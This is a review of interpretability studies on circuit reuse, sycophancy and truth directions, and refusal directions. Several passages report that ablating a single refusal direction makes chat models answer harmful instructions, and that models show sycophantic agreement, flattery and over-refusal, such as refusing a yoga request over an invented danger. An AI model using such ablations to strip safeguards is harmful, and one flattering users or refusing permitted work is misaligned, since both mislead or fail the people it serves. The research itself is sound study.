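Some of the other failures are much narrower. With eight boxes in the prompt, Qwen2.5's circuit for questions about the eighth box scores 0.92 on questions about the fourth, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit. That shortfall of 5.9 points barely exceeds the noise floor of 5.3, which accounts for the choice of test prompts but not of the prompts used in the search. When Rai and colleagues searched on two separate halves of the same variant's data, the two circuits shared about 73% of their edges. Some of the failed transfers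 may therefore come from an unstable search rather than a second mechanism.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In Llama, the circuit found on sentences with three names scores 0.98 on sentences with two names, better than the two-name circuit's own 0.90. But the two-name circuit scores only 0.57 on three names, compared with 0.98 for the three-name circuit. Perhaps the model does everything for three names that it does for two, plus something extra. Or perhaps it has two partly overlapping mechanisms, and the one for three names could also handle two but normally doesn't.

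Rai and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Faithfulness can't distinguish them, because it measures what a circuit can do alone, not what the full model relies on. Researchers could learn more by ablating, in the full model, the edges that are in the two-name circuit but not in the three-name circuit. If the model then did badly on two-name sentences, the three-name circuit could not be the whole mechanism for them.

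Two circuits can share most of their edges and still fail on each other's examples. Pairs that failed in both directions typically shared 62% of their edges, compared with 71% for pairs that transferred one way and 70% for pairs that transferred both ways. Two random sets of the same size would share about 5%. Counting shared edges would therefore not have shown which pairs transferred.

### Grouping the examples first

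Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before averaging, so that examples in the same group have high scores on similar edges. They then average the scores within each group and find one circuit per group. The grouping does not use information about which task or variant an example came from.

When the program sorted three mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples of a single task. In GPT-2 Small, each group's circuit worked on its own task and hardly at all on the other. To test whether smaller datasets alone could make circuits more specialised, Rai and colleagues also split the data at random into groups of the same sizes. The random groups produced circuits that worked on both tasks, so the specialisation must have come from how the program sorted the examples.

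Within a single task, grouping was less successful. For four of the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, circuits from different groups clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed this more weakly. Random groups showed the same separation for two of the seven. For all the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups to the number of variants, because the automatic rule typically made ten groups for only two or three variants.

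Grouping examples together does not show that they share a mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, the program divided two tasks into seven groups. Two groups consisted of prompts that used letters as names, but only one of them produced a circuit that did best on those prompts. The method depends on accurate edge scores, and two examples might get similar scores because their wording is alike. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses for further tests.

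### When shared components are good evidence

In an earlier study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found two tasks that did seem to share much of a circuit. They took a circuit that other researchers had found for the name task in GPT-2 Small, reproduced it in GPT-2 Medium, and asked whether that model also used it to name colours. Each prompt in the colour task gives one worked example, then describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them.

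In the name task, some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice. Inhibition heads then steer later heads, called mover heads, away from "Tom", so the mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the answer. In the colour task, some heads detect that the object in the question, say a pencil, appeared earlier. Content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about, and mover heads copy its colour. Both circuits use a repeated word to decide what to copy, but the name circuit uses it to rule out a wrong answer, while the colour circuit uses it to find the right one.

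Of the 32 heads that appear in at least one of the circuits, 25 appear in both, an overlap of 78%. Only the name circuit includes the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Only the colour circuit includes the three content gatherers. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues also analysed a task in which the model completes a range of years. The circuit for that task has 18 components, of which four also appear in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. The large overlap between the name and colour circuits therefore isn't just due to some heads being important for every task.

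The overlap leaves it unclear what the two tasks share. Both end with copying a word from the prompt, so the mover heads could be general copying heads that the model uses regardless of how it chose the word. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem when comparing two tasks that both end in a yes or a no. The heads those tasks share might combine the evidence, or they might only produce the answer.

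GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours, so they gave no useful signal. If the connection from the name task also worked here, making these heads attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads attend to those colours less. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no correct answer became wrong.

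The rise in accuracy is not very strong evidence by itself, because the researchers had supplied the information about which colours were wrong, and the negative mover head lowers the scores of those colours directly. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The behaviour of the mover heads is stronger evidence, because the researchers had not changed those heads. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues had predicted these changes from the name task, which they could not have done from a list of shared heads alone. The prediction could have failed, since the inhibition heads might have had no effect on the mover heads when the prompt was about colours.

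Merullo and colleagues don't report the same intervention on four random heads, which would have shown whether these four were special. They ran such a control for the content gatherers. Blocking those heads' attention to the question lowered accuracy to 35%, close to guessing among three colours, whereas blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

The inhibition heads also don't help with colours in the unmodified model. When Merullo and colleagues replaced these heads' output with output from another prompt, the model's margin in favour of the right answer improved by 1–3%. Modifying the model showed that the connection between the inhibition and mover heads works on colour prompts, but not that the model normally uses it to choose a colour. A fair conclusion is that the model uses the same heads in both tasks to detect repetition and to copy, but selects what to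 copy in different ways. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* counts the study as proof that circuits can be reused, but warns against assuming that they will or won't be reused in a new setting.

### Many explanations for one network

Rai and colleagues showed that one circuit can contain several mechanisms. Several circuits can also fit a single behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

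One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each of these circuits by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

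For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if any output above 0.2 counts as "on", but AND if the threshold is 0.7. XOR also has more than one formula. It can be written as "at least one input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and each formula needs different intermediate gates.

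Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that carry out its steps. This sets a higher standard, because the explanation also has to predict the results of activation patching. They tested two algorithms for XOR on the same network. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't settle which explanation was right, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation.

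These are toy networks without attention heads, and nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would. Researchers have also proposed competing algorithms for networks trained on modular addition, so uniqueness is in question there too.

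If one behaviour has many circuits, finding different circuits for behaviours A and B doesn't show that they have different mechanisms. The search may have returned two of the many circuits that fit a single mechanism. Transfer tests partly guard against this mistake, because if both circuits describe one mechanism, the circuit found for A should also work on B's examples, and vice versa. A failed transfer is therefore better evidence of separate mechanisms than low overlap between the circuits.

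### What controls can rule out

If researchers try enough explanations, some will fit by luck. Suppose each wrong explanation has a 1% chance of fitting, and researchers try 500 wrong ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Controls measure how easily a method succeeds when there is nothing to find.

One option is to run the whole search on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the search finds equally convincing explanations there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned. But faithfulness is a poor measure for this comparison. An untrained network doesn't favour the right answer, so m(G) and m(∅) are almost equal and the formula divides by nearly zero. Rai and colleagues had a similar problem with one variant on Qwen2.5, which had a noise floor of about 122 percentage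 points, and excluded it. A random network needs a different test, such as whether the circuit reproduces whatever the network outputs.

Matched controls keep the trained network and randomise the researchers' choice instead. Testing random heads in the colour experiment ruled out the possibility that blocking any three heads in those layers would have lowered accuracy, and testing random groups of examples ruled out the possibility that any division of the data would have produced specialised circuits. The random heads should come from the same layers, because heads in other layers may do different work, and the random groups should be the same size, because a larger group may give a more stable circuit.

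A comparison with an upper limit can be just as useful. Circuits that failed to transfer in either direction shared 62% of their edges, compared with 5% for random sets of edges and 73% for circuits from two halves of the same data. Researchers might have taken the overlap as proof of a shared mechanism if they had compared it only with the 5%, and they would have seen little sign of a difference if they had compared it only with the 73%.

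These controls don't show that an explanation is unique. A circuit can beat every random alternative and still be one of thousands that fit equally well. To choose between two good explanations, researchers need an experiment where the two predict different results.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers reply that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Wu and colleagues, who responded in 2024 to the dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues had described. Wu and colleagues argued that explanations from their method still let people predict and control the model, whichever route was involved. Physicists have similarly long used both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

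This is a good reply if the purpose is to predict or control behaviour that researchers can test directly. Someone who wants to stop the small network from computing XOR needs an intervention that works, and doesn't need to know which of the 45,543 interpretations is right. The reply is less helpful for a unifying claim, which is about how many mechanisms there are. If one explanation attributes two behaviours to a common mechanism and an equally good one attributes them to separate mechanisms, we can't tell which is correct from the fact that both are useful.

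Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards for researchers who want a unique explanation, such as requiring it to give causal grounds for leaving out parts of the network. But a unifying claim may not need a unique explanation. If both behaviours depend on the same head in every explanation that fits the evidence, researchers can claim that shared dependence without knowing which explanation is right.

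## Behaviours that share a name but separate under intervention

Researchers who suspect that two behaviours have separate mechanisms can look for an intervention that disrupts one but not the other. Neuropsychologists have reasoned this way about patients with brain injuries since the 1950s, and they have long disagreed about what the results prove. Their arguments are relevant to sycophancy and truthfulness, two terms that each cover several behaviours of a language model.

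### Single and double dissociations

Damage to the temporal lobes of the brain can impair the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This single dissociation suggests that the damaged area serves vision in particular. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber thought in 1955 that such evidence was too weak, because both abilities might depend on the area, with sight more vulnerable to damage (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*). Karl Lashley had already seen a similar difference in vulnerability in rats. They had serious trouble running a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, but could still run a simpler one after losing as much as half.

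An ablation can stop one of a network's behaviours and leave another intact even when both use the same mechanism. Suppose one-step and three-step sums draw on a shared resource of 100 units, of which one-step sums need 30 and three-step sums need 80. An ablation that removes 40 units leaves 60, which is enough for the one-step sums but not for the three-step sums.

Teuber's remedy was a double dissociation, in which a second patient, with damage elsewhere, shows the opposite pattern. If another ablation stopped the one-step sums but not the three-step sums, the shared resource couldn't explain the result, because any loss large enough to stop the easy sums would stop the hard ones too. Teuber wrote as if a double dissociation were conclusive proof of separate mechanisms. Davies sees the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Separate mechanisms often explain a double dissociation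 better than anything else does, but researchers still have to consider the alternatives.

A double dissociation can arise by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2022) found apparent double dissociations in a neural network with only one mechanism, and attributed them to the tails of the bell curve of the network's performance. Researchers who try enough ablations in such a network will find some that happen to hurt behaviour A much more than B and others that do the reverse, and can then pair one of each. A double dissociation that they predicted in advance would be much better evidence of separate mechanisms.

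### One variable with opposite effects

A single mechanism can also produce a double dissociation without any luck, as Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*. This can happen if the two behaviours respond to it in opposite directions. Suppose users correct a model, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, and researchers measure how often it accepts right corrections and resists wrong ones. Here are some invented results:

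| Intervention | Accepts right corrections | Resists wrong corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Steering towards agreement | 98% | 30% |
| Steering away from agreement | 30% | 98% |
| Ablating head 1 | 95% | 70% |
| Ablating head 2 | 70% | 95% |
| Ablating head 3 | 60% | 55% |

Steering a model towards agreement makes it worse at resisting wrong corrections but no worse at accepting right ones, and steering it away from agreement does the reverse. One variable, how readily the model defers to users, can explain this double dissociation. A more deferential model accepts more corrections, whether they are right or wrong.

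State-trace analysis tests this explanation by plotting one behaviour against the other, with a point for each intervention. Suppose a single variable p drives both behaviours, so that t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p), and each behaviour is monotonic in p, meaning that it only ever rises or only ever falls as p increases. Each value of t₁ then corresponds to one value of p (ignoring flat stretches), which also fixes t₂:

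t₂ = g₂(g₁⁻¹(t₁))

All the points must then lie on a single curve that never changes direction. The first five rows of the table do, because resistance falls steadily as acceptance rises. Ablating head 3 gives 60% acceptance and only 55% resistance, far below the curve, which would put resistance between 95% and 98% at that acceptance.

Ablating head 3 makes both behaviours worse than they are with no intervention, but switching from one steering direction to the other improves one behaviour and worsens the other. Dunn and Kirsner called this pattern a reversed association. No single variable can produce both results if each behaviour is monotonic in it.

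*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* replies that Dunn and Kirsner's objection matters only if researchers don't know which way each behaviour responds. If both behaviours improve as p increases, a change in p can't worsen one and improve the other, so a double dissociation is enough to rule out a single variable. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, agree that it is enough if every relationship runs in the same direction. That assumption is reasonable for brain damage, which rarely improves performance, but risky for steering, where researchers can increase or decrease the same variable.

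A broken curve shows that there is more than one variable, but not that each behaviour has its own. Head 3 might help the model work out the right answer, which the model needs both to accept right corrections and to resist wrong ones. Both behaviours would then depend on the same two variables, deference and knowledge. Kadlec and van Rooij show that two tasks can produce a reversed association even when they share both of their processes.

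Researchers can also mistake several mechanisms for one. If they only steer along one direction at different strengths, the points may fall on a single curve however many mechanisms there are, because only one thing varies. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of how people recognise faces, notes that several variables that depend on one another can also produce one curve. The test therefore needs different kinds of intervention.

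It also requires researchers to assume monotonicity in advance. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* points out that a broken curve may just mean that this assumption was wrong. For example, if strong steering makes a model incoherent, a behaviour may rise and then fall as the steering gets stronger, so a single variable would produce a bent curve.

### Three behaviours called sycophancy

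Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this tendency, which some researchers treat as one trait, has separate parts. The paper defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim when the model can give the right answer, and genuine agreement as repeating a claim that is true. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, whatever the claim.

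Vennemeyer and colleagues counted the model as knowing an answer only if, when asked neutrally, it assigned that answer about 2.7 times the probability of any alternative and produced it in at least 80% of 50 attempts. Without this filter, they would have mistaken some ignorance for sycophancy. Their nine datasets covered arithmetic and simple facts. To study praise, they added flattering sentences to some replies and lukewarm ones, such as calling a question passable, to others. They included the lukewarm sentences so that the direction for praise wouldn't detect just any remark about the user.

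The direction for each behaviour was the average of the activations at the end of replies that showed it, minus the average for all other replies. AUROC measures how well a direction picks out its behaviour. It is the chance that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it, so it is 0.5 for a useless direction and 1 for a perfect one. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, the directions separated sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97.

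In the early layers, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means two directions point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Their similarity dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same structure in four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

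The drop to 0.07 does not show that the two kinds of agreement have nothing in common. Suppose the network represents agreement along a direction *a*, and whether the user's claim is true along a perpendicular direction *t*. If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, subtracting the averages gives a multiple of *a* + *t* for genuine agreement and of *a* − *t* for sycophantic agreement. The similarity between these is

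cosine = (|*a*|² − |*t*|²) ÷ (|*a*|² + |*t*|²)

It is close to 1 while the truth signal is weak and falls to 0 when the two signals are equally strong, even though both directions still contain all of *a*. A single agreement signal combined with a growing truth signal would therefore produce the same pattern.

### How selectively steering acted

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three of the models along each direction. The table gives the average change across layers in the behaviour they targeted, and in whichever of the other two changed most, both in percentage points:

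| Model | Target | Change in target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
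| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This selectivity is weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate than it looks, because a single agreement variable would give the same results. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore pushed sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, since neither had room to move the other way. Raising a single variable would increase agreement with false claims and leave agreement with true ones at its maximum. Lowering it would reduce agreement with true claims and leave agreement with false ones at zero. On a state-trace plot, the points would form an L-shaped curve, which one variable can produce.

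A harder set of 2,451 questions about common misconceptions avoids most of this problem, because Qwen3-30B agreed with many false claims there before any steering:

| Steering | Agreed with a false claim | Agreed with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Away from genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |
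| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Steering towards genuine agreement raises the rates of agreement with both true and false claims. Steering towards sycophantic agreement gives more agreement with false claims than this, and less with true ones. Together these results form a reversed association, so a single agreement variable does not fit them. But the two kinds of steering differ by only 2.0 and 2.8 points. With this many questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about one point, so the 2.0-point difference could be chance, although using the same questions in every run makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The result is better evidence against a single variable than the cleaner experiment, but it is not strong.

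The case for separating praise from sycophantic agreement is stronger. Both had room to rise, and steering towards one raised it with little effect on the other. If both came from a general tendency to please the user, steering towards either would have raised both. A single variable could still explain the result if praise were at one end, agreement with false claims at the other and the unmodified model in between, but that seems far-fetched.

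Vennemeyer and colleagues used a narrow measure of praise, however. They had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and used a classifier to score how flattering the adjective was. This doesn't show how often the model would give unprompted praise in conversation, for which they had no natural benchmark.

Other researchers, including some who work on persona directions, have successfully steered sycophancy as one trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mix. If praise and agreement have perpendicular directions of equal length, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so steering along it changes both. The fact that one vector controls several behaviours is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

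### The search for one direction of truth

Researchers have also looked for a single direction that separates true statements from false ones, usually by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. In 2023 and 2024, several groups reported probes that could do this, and Marks and Tegmark found that theirs worked across topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann showed that some earlier probes failed on negated statements. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" was unreliable on sentences like "Paris is not in Australia".

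Bürger and colleagues explained such failures in 2024 with two directions instead of one. A general direction *g* separates true from false in every sentence, while a second direction *q* does so for affirmative sentences but points the wrong way for negated ones. A probe that learns only from affirmative sentences picks up *g* + *q*. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. If the two directions are perpendicular, the probe's score for a negated statement is

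τ × (|*g*|² − |*q*|²)

If *q* is the stronger of the two, the score has the wrong sign and the probe mistakes true statements for false ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in Llama 3.1 8B, but only in some layers. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements was almost perfect on new ones. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it worked well only from the middle layers on. The direction that depends on negation accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, compared with about 10% for the general direction. Each accounts for about 33% at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, and the general direction dominates in later layers. The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe only one stage of the model's processing.

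Even in the later layers, the general direction doesn't work for every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, little better than chance, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but the first probe didn't detect it. The model can verify a list of two by checking each city separately, without counting, so the first probe may have learned something that works only for that shortcut.

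For arithmetic, the failure may partly reflect difficulty, as in a single dissociation. A probe trained on sums with one operation did well on new ones, worse on sums with two and worse still on sums with three. But no direction separated true from false statements well on the three-operation sums. The model may not have computed the answer by the point where the probe reads its activations, which would leave little for any probe to detect. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out an effect of length.

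The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to simple factual tasks without such instructions, but scored an average of 0.96 with them.

### From false statements to deception

A detector of false statements would be more useful if it could also detect lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also tested sycophantic lies by asking the model a science question neutrally, then asking it again with a biography of a supposedly expert user who stated an answer. They counted the second reply as a lie if the model changed its answer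 to match the user's.

In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements, and true ones counted as lies. This separates whether a statement is literally true from whether it deceives the user.

Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth worked well on the other four, but mostly failed on sycophantic lies and pretended dishonesty, with AUROCs of about 0.55. On pretended dishonesty, a probe that tracked literal truth would have been reliably backwards, scoring near 0, and one that tracked honesty towards the user would have scored near 1, so the probes apparently tracked neither.

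Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. They conclude that some directions work for every kind of truth, and that probes trained on a single kind don't find them. So failed transfer between two probes doesn't show that a network has no common truth direction. But a direction that works for every kind of truth isn't necessarily a common mechanism. It could be a sum of separate directions, like the average of praise and agreement, a possibility that Ying and colleagues suggest.

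To separate general truth directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe on all the datasets and removed the direction it found from the activations. The directions they then found in each dataset were accurate for their own kind of truth and close to chance for the others. They argue that general and specific directions coexist, along with others that cover a few kinds of truth. Some of the specific directions may reflect quirks of wording, since another language model wrote most of the statements.

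They also found that ordinary cosine similarity predicts transfer poorly. It explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, while a version that gives less weight to dimensions in which the activations barely vary explained 98%. A low ordinary cosine, like the one between the praise and agreement directions, is therefore weak evidence of separation on its own.

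How well probes for other kinds of truth detect sycophantic lies depends partly on the model's training. In the 70-billion-parameter model, these probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version and 0.62 in the version trained to act as a chatbot. A unifying claim about truth may therefore fit a base model better than the chatbot made from it.

### Reading, changing and what would have happened

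None of these probe results shows that a model uses the directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found evidence that only capable models have consistent truth directions, but it leaves open whether models use them to make predictions. *Position* describes computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim and argues that evidence for one level doesn't establish a claim at the next.

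Association is the lowest level of evidence. If a probe predicts from the activations *h* whether a statement is true, then P(true | *h*) differs from P(true), so the activations carry information about truth. But something earlier in the network might produce both that information and the model's answer, in which case the answer might not depend on the part that the probe reads.

An intervention tests this by changing *h* and measuring the average effect on the model's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues steered along truth directions and compared the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap in favour of the right answer by 0.05 on average, which raised the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07, which lowered those odds by about 7%.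 The general direction was thus worse for improving answers, although it was the best for reading truth across domains. The effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge may favour directions that come from factual statements.

Steering, like patching, may succeed by a route that the model doesn't normally use. According to *Position*, the direction might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that works only on the tested prompts. The evidence would be more convincing if the effect transferred to new kinds of text and the interventions combined predictably with the rest of the model's computation. In a pilot audit of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, *Position* found that about half could be read as going beyond their evidence. The audit judged claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without implying causation.

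A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, such as whether the model would have answered this user honestly if some internal state had been different. Average effects can't establish that. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers to 50 of 100 prompts, and steering reduces this to 40. Steering may have made 10 sycophantic answers honest and no honest answers sycophantic, or it may have made 40 sycophantic answers honest and 30 honest answers sycophantic. The average effect is the same, but only in the first case does every user who got an honest answer before steering still get one.

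Researchers can run the same prompt with and without the steering and keep everything else fixed, which neuropsychologists can't do with a patient. This shows how the steering changes the model's response to that prompt. To conclude what the model would have answered if it had represented the user's claim as false, they also need to know that the steering changes this representation and nothing else important. *Position* argues that such a conclusion requires an explicit causal model, including a statement of what stays fixed.

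## How different kinds of refusal share one control

Chatbots may refuse a request because it is dangerous, leaves out information the model needs, or asks for something a text program can't do. Researchers at first seemed to have found a single direction in the model's activations behind refusal. Later studies found many directions, but steering along any of them had much the same effect.

### The single-direction claim

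Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model they found one direction that they called necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga, which one model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

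Arditi and colleagues computed the direction by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones. The only naturally occurring refusals they tested were of harmful instructions, not of incomplete or unanswerable requests. It is also unclear what the direction represents. If a model refuses every harmful request in the sample and answers every harmless one, the difference between the two groups' averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and accept that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". The yoga reply fits that reading, because it described a made-up danger instead of simply declining.

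*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. A model tricked into answering may still represent the request as harmful. Recognising harm therefore seems to be a separate step from refusing.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six categories concern safety and policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human, and two cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last is over-refusal, where the model turns down a harmless request that sounds dangerous,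 such as asking how to annihilate bed bugs.

To get a direction for each category of refusal, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activations for prompts the model should answer from the average for prompts it should refuse. In Google's Gemma 2, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The similarity was 0.13 between general safety refusals and incomplete requests, and −0.06 between over-refusal and incomplete requests. Joad and colleagues describe 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, although 26 of the 55 pairs are above 0.6, most of them pairs of safety categories. Directions from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity of about 0.97 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

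Two kinds of refusal can have directions with a similarity of 0.5 even if they have no mechanism in common, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of ordinary prompts. Suppose the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the ordinary prompts are all equally far apart, so the two kinds of refusal are no closer to each other than to ordinary prompts. The three averages form an equilateral triangle, and the two refusal directions are the sides that meet at the corner for ordinary prompts. The angle between them is 60°, which gives a cosine of 0.5. The values near 0.9 and near 0 are more informative than the typical ones.

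### What steering changed

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Here are the ranges for Gemma 2, where "safety directions" includes the one for over-refusal:

| Steering | Warranted refusals, 7 safety directions | Unwarranted refusals, 7 safety directions | Warranted refusals, 4 other directions | Unwarranted refusals, 4 other directions |
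|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| Moderate | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| Strong | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| Strongest | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

Joad and colleagues compare this to a single knob. Steering more strongly along any of the directions makes the model refuse more harmful and more harmless prompts. The directions' effects are most alike under the strongest steering, when the model refuses nearly everything and there is little left to distinguish them. With moderate steering, the safety directions cause many more unwarranted refusals than the others. With weak steering, unwarranted refusals fall from 50% to between 20% and 29%. Pushing a model towards refusal should not have this effect, so these figures need some caution.

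One control could produce these results even though the directions differ. Suppose the model refuses when its activations *h* contain enough of a control direction *c*. Steering along a direction *d* with strength *α* changes the amount from *c*·*h* to

*c*·*h* + *α*(*c*·*d*)

If *c* and *d* have length 1, *c*·*d* is their cosine similarity, so only the overlap with *c* matters. Two perpendicular directions can each have a similarity of 0.7 with *c*, and steering along either will have the same effect on the control. A direction with less overlap needs more strength to have that effect, which would explain why the four other directions lag behind.

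But the results would look similar even if there were no common control. A model could have one mechanism for declining dangerous requests and another for replying that a request is unclear. Strengthening either one would produce more refusals, and the refusal rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

The wording of the replies does depend on the direction. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that steered models gave for refusing harmful prompts. When they steered Gemma 2 along the directions for unsupported requests and for treating the model as human, the reason was always its limits as an AI. Along the direction for incomplete requests, the reason in 76% of refusals was that the request was unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3, where steering along the direction for treating the model as human most often produced a safety reason (48%).

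Joad and colleagues also tested whether the directions track the topic of the prompts instead of the reason for refusing. They rewrote the prompts used to find a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal, and then steered the model along the resulting direction. After one rewrite of safety prompts, refusals that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts did not have this effect. Three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals raised the number of refusals that cited safety from 26 to between 30 and 33. They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but the evidence depends heavily on one of the six rewrites.

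### What remained after removing the safety direction

Ablation gives better evidence than steering about whether different refusals share parts, because removing a mechanism that handles only dangerous requests should not affect other refusals. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from safety refusals, most safety refusals disappeared. They summarize the remaining refusal rate in the four non-safety categories as roughly 30% to 50%, though individual results ranged from 11% to 49%.

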